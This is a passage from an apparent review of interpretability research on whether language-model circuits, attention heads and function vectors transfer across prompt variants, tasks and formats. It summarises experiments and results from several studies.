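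The threshold has a different weakness, because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the chance that a second search on the same variant would find another circuit. Circuits found on two separate halves of one variant shared 58% of their combined edges. For pairs in which only one circuit transferred, the median overlap was 55%, so those circuits differed in structure only slightly more than two circuits found on the same variant.

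Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for different mechanisms. The circuits in these pairs shared 30% to 48% of their edges. In three of the seven, one direction crossed the threshold for failure by only 0.02 or less. The clearest case is GPT-2 on sentences that replace the names with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". The circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Replacing names with letters also caused failures in both directions in the other two models.

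### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

A successful transfer doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about boxes, then ran one search on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

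The two single-task circuits are useless on each other's prompts, yet searching on the mixture produces one circuit that does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. The search has combined two mechanisms, which can't be detected from the faithfulness score. Searching on a mixture doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both tasks. A cruder search method, used on the same mixture, gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

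The same thing could happen within a task. If a model handles short and long lists differently, a circuit search on prompts of both kinds could return the two circuits merged, and a researcher might interpret the result as one algorithm. Testing the merged circuit on short lists alone would succeed, but it wouldn't show that the model handles long lists the same way.

Rai and colleagues therefore sort the prompts before they look for a circuit:

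1. Estimate the importance of every edge for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Group prompts whose sets of edges are similar, using a standard clustering method.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

When the prompts came from different tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task, even though the method had no access to the task labels.

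Within a task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 87% to 100% of the prompts were placed in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. The groups' circuits also clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven when the prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, grouping wasn't consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

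Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of variants within a task. Without this number, it typically produced about ten groups for two or three variants. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which a researcher then has to test.

### Families of prompts within one task

Grouping prompts can show that they use different edges, but not what those edges carry. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt and labels the signals in it. The method starts from heads that directly affect the answer and identifies what makes each one attend where it does. It splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, along the directions the head uses to compute attention, and removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold.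 The removed contributions become edges, and the process repeats for the heads that produced them.

This method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so researchers don't have to choose ablation values, a choice that concerned Miller and colleagues. They still have to choose a threshold, and the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's output.

Franco and colleagues applied it to IOI sentences with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated clearly into two groups according to whether the indirect object came first or second, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small groups based on wording instead. The same change to a prompt can therefore affect the circuit in one model but not in another of similar size.

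Head 9.9, the main Name Mover, appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". Head 9.9 matches the two and attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this feature can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated and parallel structure.

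The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. Franco and colleagues found that 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a label that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text, and they call the interpretations suggestive. The finding that the signals differ comes from comparing their directions, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

Other results suggest that the order of the names matters. Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit scores consistently higher when the right name comes second. In Rai and colleagues' results for GPT-2, the circuit for sentences with the right name first scores 0.52 on sentences with the right name second, while the circuit for those sentences scores 0.85. Their grouping method roughly separated the two orders in GPT-2 but put them together in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Nainani and colleagues found that when both names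 are repeated, head 2.2 attends much more to whichever name came first.

Given these results, a change of mechanism best explains GPT-2's differences between the two orders. The Name Mover still moves a name to the output, but the model finds that name differently.

Franco and colleagues saw a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components for IOI sentences translated into different languages, and the circuits again grouped first by the order of the names. Within each order they grouped by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. Languages with more distant grammars tended to have more distant circuits (correlation 0.83), though this rests on only six pairs of languages.

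### Telling the explanations apart

The scoring method is the easiest explanation to check because the circuit and the prompts can stay the same. A researcher can score the circuit with several kinds of ablation, with and without token positions, and restore paths from any token that has no counterpart in the original prompts. If the failure shrinks, the test caused at least part of it. Nainani and colleagues identified S2 Hacking by comparing each head's attention in the isolated circuit with its attention in the full model. Reporting the logit differences for the circuit and the full model alongside their ratio also helps, since it shows which of the two changed.

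If the failure remains, the researcher can find a circuit on the new prompts and look at the heads that appear in both circuits. A head's behaviour can change because its input has changed or because it responds differently to the same input. To distinguish these cases, the researcher patches the signal that reached the head's queries, keys or values on the old prompts into the run on the new prompts.

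| Experiment | Scoring method at fault | Different mechanism | Unstable node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how the circuit is scored | Failure shrinks | Failure remains | Failure remains |
| Compare the signals that reach a shared head | Much the same | Different | May be the same |
| Give the head its old signal on the new prompts | Acts as before | Acts as before | Acts differently |

For the last row, the researcher should look at the head's own attention and output as well as the final logits, because the logits also depend on other heads. An odd response is weak evidence about the head if the patched signal never occurs naturally on the new prompts.

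More than one explanation can be right. The scoring method explains the scores above 1 on the sentences that repeat "Mary", but the full model also behaves differently on those sentences because its S-Inhibition heads receive two competing signals.

For the sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y", nobody has yet established whether the model uses a different mechanism or the heads are unstable. Rai and colleagues compared edges and faithfulness scores, which can't distinguish these explanations. In GPT-2, a direct test would be to force the Name Movers to attend to the letter "Y" and see whether they raise its logit as they do for "Mary". If they do, researchers should look for the difference in the earlier heads that determine where the Name Movers attend.

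## Whether circuits separate one task from another, and whether smaller units do better

A circuit made up of parts that the model needs for almost everything will seem to transfer wherever researchers test it, even if it doesn't describe how the model does the task. To rule this out, researchers have to test circuits on unrelated tasks as well as on new versions of the same task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran such tests on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They checked whether each circuit was consistent, meaning that it uses mostly the same nodes from one example of a task to the next, and specific, meaning that it matters more to its own task than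 other tasks' circuits do.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani scored every node on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and once with neurons. Their measure of consistency is

reuse = average over examples of (nodes in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit / nodes in the example's circuit)

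If an example's circuit has 10 nodes and 8 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 80%.

A node can recur without mattering, so they also set every node in the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing a large part of a network usually does some harm, whatever the part does. They therefore compared this with removing the same number of random nodes, of the same types, from outside the circuit:

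necessity = (accuracy without the random nodes − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

Suppose a model gets 90% of addition problems right. Its accuracy falls to 30% without the addition circuit, to 80% without the random nodes, and to 50% on average without one of the other five circuits. The necessity is (80 − 30) / 90, or 0.56. Removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, and removing one of the others lowers it by 40 on average, so the specificity gap is 20 points.

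They scored the nodes with RelP and EAP-IG, two gradient-based estimates of activation patching. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find their neuron circuits. EAP-IG scores nodes similarly but averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
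| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

In the circuits Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own heads and MLP blocks reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit. The contrast remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

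### Why the component circuits are so alike

The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either (the Jaccard index). In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

The selection rule makes some of this overlap hard to avoid. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 24 of them, and nearly all of those were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and removing almost all of them would probably ruin any task, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a task-specific circuit in this model. The selection rule also left too few MLP blocks outside the circuit for a random control with the same mix of components.

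Li and Subramani avoided part of this problem in another experiment. For each pair of tasks, they removed only the components that belonged to one circuit and not the other. For most tasks, removing these exclusive components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components for other tasks may be noise from the scoring method, or may be relevant but unable to support the task by themselves.

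These results apply less clearly to circuits found by hand with path patching. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads and no MLP blocks, so removing it might harm unrelated tasks much less.

### Neurons and learned features

Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. The overlap between those two was 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair exceeded 0.19 in any model.

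Neuron reuse is low partly because Li and Subramani kept so many neurons. The top 10% in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 neurons per example, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the 24,000 presumably have small scores, and small changes could easily move them in or out of the top 10%. But this can't explain the whole gap between neurons and components, because neurons recurred much less at every circuit size from the top 1% to the top 30%.

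The IOI results suggest another reason. Removing the recurring IOI neurons didn't change the model's accuracy on IOI, so the neurons that recurred most weren't necessary for choosing the name.

Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed the top 10% of features for each prompt, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. However, each prompt's set was several times larger than 256, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more features.

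This is a problem for anyone who builds a circuit from the units that recur across prompts. IOI prompts have the same wording but different names, so the units that recur most reliably may be responding to the wording.

Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Here the specificity gap is a percentage of normal accuracy:

| Nodes in Gemma 2 2B | Average reuse | Specificity gap | Average circuit size |
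|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% | About 24 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Most of the difference in reuse between features and neurons comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Using autoencoders with four times as many features didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks that Li and Subramani retested.

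Li and Subramani took 10% of all neurons but only 10% of the features that differed between the two prompts, so their neuron circuits started out about ten times larger than their feature circuits. This size difference doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits are no larger. Removing the feature circuits damaged the tasks as much as removing the neuron circuits did, with fewer nodes, but this doesn't show how small a neuron circuit could have been.

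### Shared nodes and shared algorithms

Even when two tasks share most of their nodes, the model may not solve them in the same way. Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap between the heads for IOI and those for naming an object's colour. Li and Subramani argue that a component can appear in both circuits just because every task needs it. In their experiments, addition and science questions also shared many components, though few people would expect those tasks to use the same algorithm.

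The objection is strongest against overlap figures reported alone. When Merullo and colleagues repaired the colour-task circuit, later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the scoring method. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Some of the overlap between tasks may come from the kinds of nodes a method favours, such as MLP blocks under EAP-IG.

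In reply to their own criticism, Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour operations a model can reuse, such as finding a relevant word in the prompt, and that this reuse may help it generalise. Head 15.18, one of the three heads common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, fits this description. It directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. Another head, 4.10, mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text and may often be idle.

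A node can therefore serve many tasks and still be a stable unit. If head 15.18 always fetches whatever the task is about, its measured role on addition would predict its role on IOI. The evidence for this is preliminary because it comes from 16 prompts per task and covers where the head attends but not the effect of its output.

Results on specificity differ when circuits are made of edges. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used EAP-IG to choose the top 2.5% of edges for each of ten tasks in five models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They ran each task with only another task's edges intact and gave all other edges their values from the corrupted prompt.

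The circuits for calculating with digits and for calculating with number words transferred to other tasks in similar ways. But the circuit for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 wasn't notably similar to the one for spelling out the same expression in words. Grammar circuits mostly failed on arithmetic tasks, and vice versa. Even the circuits for finding the first operation in an expression and for finding the head word of a phrase didn't work on each other's tasks, though both tasks require working out structure.

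Li and Subramani's findings can be consistent with those of Kisako and colleagues, because two tasks may use the same MLP block but send different information through it along different edges. The two papers also test specificity differently. Li and Subramani remove a circuit, which disables any general processing inside it. Kisako and colleagues keep a circuit and corrupt the rest, which mainly tests whether the circuit's edges can carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. A circuit that contains parts every task needs can therefore fail Li and Subramani's test but pass the one used by Kisako and colleagues.

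### Circuit stability and generalisation

Several studies have found that circuits have some value for predicting where a model succeeds. They would be of little use for this if they were only lists of general-purpose parts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes that a model generalises better when it uses the same circuit across different versions of a task.

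Sun scores every edge by how much ablating it would change the model's performance, and keeps all the edges instead of cutting the graph down to a small circuit. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the edges by score on each version and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between versions exceeds a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

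Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 versions of the task, one for each pairing of lengths from one to eight digits. Linking versions whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced about five groups, including one for problems with a longer first number and another for problems with a longer second number. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, but swapping the two lengths could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%, so the separate groups matched a real weakness. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 versions formed a single group, which suggests that they also share some mechanisms.

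Within a group, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. An exponential curve fitted the results for two of the groups with an R² above 0.99. An R² that high is easier to reach here because the curve has three adjustable constants and each group has only about eight points.

The second test used Boolean expressions and phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its value, but the model used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without them. Its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation. The circuits differed here too, but adding parentheses didn't hurt the model's performance.

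A change of circuit therefore accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. Sun accepts this and argues that we should expect a stable circuit only when the versions require the same procedure. Researchers need to know the task well to decide that in advance, which limits stability's usefulness as a general test.

Sun also found that letting two larger models write out their reasoning made their circuits more stable and their answers more accurate on questions about sports. Here Sun divided the questions at random, so the result measures variation between samples more than transfer between kinds of question. All three tests are correlational and cover few tasks and models.

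Consistency can also be high in a model that can't do the task, so a stable circuit doesn't by itself show that the model has learned it. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. On four of their six tasks, accuracy was near chance at that point and stayed there for most of the remaining training. This doesn't contradict Sun's results, because Li and Subramani's measure compares individual examples and Sun's compares versions of a task.

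### Arithmetic in digits and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of prediction. It covers 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including larger models than most circuit research. The researchers gave each model 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and again in English, Spanish and Italian words.

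For each format, they found the neurons that most affected the model's preference for its answer to "44 + 22" over its answer to "44 − 22". They used the model's own answers, even when these were wrong, because a search based on the right answers could pick out neurons that would help the model but weren't being used. They call the top 1% of neurons for problems written in digits the "numeric circuit".

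| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small, but larger than the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of 1% of the neurons. Models whose English and Spanish circuits overlapped more with their numeric circuit also did better in those formats.

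The numeric circuit also helped predict which problems a model would get right. De Varda and colleagues added up the estimated effects of its neurons for each problem written in words. This total was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were moderate, at 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

The size of the numeric circuit's effect on a problem in words predicted the model's failures better than its successes. When the effect was small, the model almost always got the problem wrong. When it was large, the model was more likely to be right but could still fail for other reasons.

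These totals rely on gradients, so the researchers checked them with real patches. They ran the model on the problem with its signs reversed and gave the numeric circuit's neurons their values from the original problem. The patch tended to restore more of the model's original preference on problems the model could solve. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random neurons.

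In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure of the numeric circuit did at least as well as classifiers trained to predict correct answers from the model's activations. But the model's uncertainty about its next token, which is much easier to measure, explained slightly more of the variation than the circuit did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and far more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The circuit still added some information in all three languages.

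These results show that neuron circuits with low overlap can be informative when researchers average over many examples and look at how the overlap varies. They don't show that the shared neurons do the same job in each format. De Varda and colleagues say they can tell whether two formats use the same neurons, but not what those neurons compute.

### Discourse circuits on new datasets

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) tested transfer on a task with more varied language. The model has to choose between two continuations of a sentence, and the right choice depends on a connecting word. After "Bob is hungry, so", it should choose "he goes to the canteen". After "Bob is hungry, but", it should choose "the canteen is closed".

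They found a circuit for each of 13 such relations in GPT-2 Medium, using examples from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of annotated news text. About 200 edges recovered about 90% of the full model's logit difference. They then applied these circuits to three other collections, two of which classify relations under different theories of discourse. With about 200 edges, the PDTB circuits did nearly as well as circuits found on the new data.

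The circuits transferred worst to chat messages between players of a board game, where they recovered only about 50% with 100 edges. Some failures involved interjections and sentences without a subject, both rare in the news text.

The wording of the task stayed the same across all four collections, so the results show transfer to new subject matter and styles within a fixed template. Miao and Kan also had to train GPT-2 on the task first, using other examples from PDTB, and it still answered only about 80% correctly. That training may have led the model to use one mechanism for every example in this format.

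They also tested whether the discourse circuits were specific to discourse by applying the IOI circuit, which has no obvious connection to it. The IOI circuit levelled off at about 50% on average, so much of what a discourse circuit does may be general processing. For two relations, including the one that "and" expresses, the IOI circuit did at least as well as the discourse circuits.

Sharing more edges did not make a circuit for one relation work better for another. The PDTB circuits for any two relations had about 80 to 120 of their 200 edges in common, and the correlation between this number and how well one circuit worked for the other relation was −0.007. The narrow range of overlaps may have hidden a weak relationship. When Miao and Kan applied PDTB circuits to another collection annotated in the same way, the correlation was 0.44.

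Rai and colleagues found a similarly loose relationship between overlap and transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked on each other's prompts, about the same for pairs that worked in only one direction, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both. An overlap of about 0.5 therefore gives little indication of whether a circuit will transfer. Running the circuit on the new prompts is a much better test.

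### Interventions on a shared circuit

A developer might want to remove an unwanted ability by disabling its circuit. This assumes that the circuit is specific to that ability, but most of the component circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG weren't specific to one ability. Disabling one of those would probably damage many other abilities too.

Neuron and feature circuits would allow more selective interventions, but these would still affect other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons or features eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26% to 31%.

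Low reuse creates the opposite risk. If different examples depend on different neurons, removing only the neurons that recur across examples may leave much of the ability intact, as happened with IOI. A developer who tested the removal on only a few examples could easily miss this.

Li and Subramani see a similar danger in fact editing, since many tasks may use the same weights. The danger is probably smaller than their ablations suggest, because an ablation removes the whole block's output on every prompt, while an edit such as ROME's may change almost nothing on unrelated prompts. Li and Subramani also say their results apply less directly to safety methods that change a direction in the model's activations, because those methods leave the rest of each component unchanged.

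A shared circuit can also be useful for changing a general tendency. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly had some heads in common, and the effect of those heads carried over to other kinds of relation. An intervention developed on one relation may therefore reduce the tendency more widely, though the strength of its effect would still vary with the type of relation.

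Whichever effect a developer wants, they need to measure it on tasks that weren't used to find the circuit. For a targeted intervention, they should also compare the result with removing a similar-sized circuit for an unrelated task, because removing random nodes is a weak control. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing component circuits did more damage than removing random nodes on most tasks, but only the addition circuit was even partly specific to its task.

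## Whether an activation carries the same content into a different prompt

De Varda and colleagues found that a model used some of the same neurons for sums written in digits and in words, but they couldn't tell whether those neurons did the same job in both cases. A more direct test is to copy a node's activation into a prompt that calls for a different operation. If a head's activation encodes the instruction "pick the largest number", copying it into a question about the smallest number should make the model answer with the largest.

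A 2026 study tried this with attention heads in three chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties of numbers (such as being odd or prime), the order of dates, and times of day.

### Four tests of a head

The study first looked for heads that mattered more to one kind of prompt than to the others. It zeroed each head, measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, and subtracted the largest fall on any other kind of prompt. It kept the five highest-scoring heads for each kind. No head made the top five for two kinds of prompt in the same model, but this is weak evidence about how much the tasks share, because the scoring penalises heads that matter to several tasks.

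| Test | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero | The model needs the head for this kind of prompt |
| Decodability | Predict the task from the head's activation with a simple classifier | The activation contains information about the task |
| Repair | Zero the head, then restore its normal output at some tokens of the same prompt | The head matters at those tokens |
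| Transfer | Copy the head's output into a prompt that asks for another operation | The output can carry the operation into a new context |

The score for repair is

recovery = (damage from zeroing the head − damage left after restoring it) / damage from zeroing the head

The repair test also shows when a head matters. Head 23.12 in Qwen had the largest effect on arithmetic. Restoring it at the answer tokens repaired all the damage, while restoring it throughout the question repaired only 2%. The head evidently contributes while the model is producing the answer, so it is unlikely to hold the instruction to add or subtract.

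### A patch that seemed to carry addition

Head 0.0 in Qwen was a better candidate on questions about times. Restoring it over the second half of the question repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore has most of its effect while the model processes the question, which is when the model has to detect whether to add or subtract hours.

The study then copied this head's output from questions that add hours into questions that subtract them. For example, the source might be "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" and the target the same question with "before" in place of "after". A successful patch should move the answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. Across the test pairs, patching raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. Without further controls, a researcher could conclude that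 the head carries addition.

In a same-computation control, both prompts require the same operation and differ only in wording or context. The rise there was 1.338, a factor of about 3.8, and a change of operation can't explain it. The patch also raised the scores of other answers, including impossible ones. The head seems to carry over general context from the source prompt, which fits its position in the first layer, where its only input is tokens that no other part of the model has processed.

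A same-answer control uses prompts that require different operations but have the same answer, such as "the largest of 2, 5 and 9" and "the smallest of 9, 12 and 20". If the patch changes the scores as much in this control as in the main test, it may be carrying an answer or general context instead of an operation. In the study's main test, patching all five selected heads between Mistral's comparison questions lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. In the same-answer control, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the study couldn't attribute the change to the comparison in the source prompt.

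The study also patched some prompts with their own activations to check that the patching procedure did no damage by itself. For Llama on the comparison questions, this had almost no effect.

These are the single heads that passed the repair test on the question's tokens and then went through the transfer test:

| Model and prompts | Head | Best repair at question tokens | Change in log-probability of source's answer |
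|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (no clear gain over controls) |

Two groups of five heads in Mistral failed in the same way. So a head can be necessary for a task, contain readable information about it, and restore the correct behavior on its own prompt, yet have no specific effect when its output is moved to another prompt.

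Directions did no better in the few cases the study tried. One subspace of head 14.15 in Qwen, which carried information about ordering, raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 0.222. It didn't change the top answer on any of ten prompts where the model was close to undecided. In a test on expressions like (a ± b) × c, a classifier could easily read the choice between plus and minus from Qwen's activations. But pushing the activation from plus to minus produced the intended answer in 0 of 32 trials, as did pushing it from minus to plus. One of these two pushes also had almost no effect by other measures, so its failure is weak evidence.

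The study ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. It also tested only selected heads, leaving out MLP blocks and most combinations of heads, which may have carried the operation.

### Function vectors, which do move

A failed transfer means little unless the same method can detect a successful one. Function vectors provide a known case. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by giving a model several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They then took these steps:

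1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10.
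5. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads:

function vector = average output of head 1 + … + average output of head 10

Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, makes the model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy on a word given without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only words the model got right when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

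The vectors also worked in ordinary text. When prompted with 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The same ten heads are used for every task here, and their combined output specifies which task the model should do. This is good evidence that the group of heads is stable, but not that any one of the ten is.

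### Supplying a task and overriding one

A function vector only has to supply a task when the prompt is a single word such as "hot", which doesn't specify one. But a question about the smallest number already specifies a task, so a patch also has to overcome the effect of the network's other representations of that task.

The 2026 study of chat models tested both situations in Qwen. A function vector raised success on comparison prompts from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the comparison open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%. The first result shows that the method can detect a task representation in an open prompt, but not that it would detect one in the harder setting, where the heads failed.

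The study therefore trained three copies of a two-layer model to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one copy, a patch to the residual stream raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control patch of the same size. The other two copies couldn't be used as tests because they didn't form a compact representation of the operation. This shows that a patch can in principle override an instruction, but the evidence comes from the residual stream of a tiny model, not from an attention head in a chat model.

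Some overrides succeed in larger models too. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", and GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 52.7% of the time, up from 2.4%. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this more systematically. They gave a model examples of one task, then replaced the whole residual stream at the prompt's last token in one middle layer with its value from examples of another task.

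| Task in the examples | Task in the patched state | Accuracy on the first task, unpatched | Accuracy on the second task, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Hendel and colleagues took each state from a prompt that ended in an unrelated word, so the patch couldn't already contain the answer to the new question. This rules out one of the explanations that a same-answer control tests for.

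Replacing a whole state probably works more often because it also removes the information the last token has gathered about the target prompt's original task. Patching one head leaves that information in the rest of the residual stream, which is the bypass that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe. So a head might carry an operation whose effect is too weak to overcome that information. The failed transfers in Qwen, Llama and Mistral are evidence that no single head tested carries a strong instruction that works across prompts, but these heads could still contribute to such an instruction.

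### Content mixed with format

A vector that still works in a different prompt may encode more than the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) collected function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors that shared a format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

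To see what the vectors carried, they wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of translation from English into French. In one case, the last word was "salty" and the model favoured a French translation. The researchers added an antonym vector from each format and recorded which token gained the most probability:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
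|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open, French | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions carried a tendency to open answers with a bracket. The concept vectors come from different heads. To choose them, Opiełka and colleagues compared each head's outputs on all pairs of prompts and checked whether they were more alike when the prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They then summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to form the concept vectors.

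The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 20 shared at most four heads. Patching activations from one format into another still picked out the function-vector heads. The heads with the strongest effect on the answer were therefore not the ones whose content was most stable across formats, and a search by patching alone would tend to miss those stable heads.

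Concept vectors had smaller effects when the formats matched and did little on a bare word. They are better evidence that a representation is stable than that the model mainly relies on it to do the task.

### Neurons that matter but carry nothing specific

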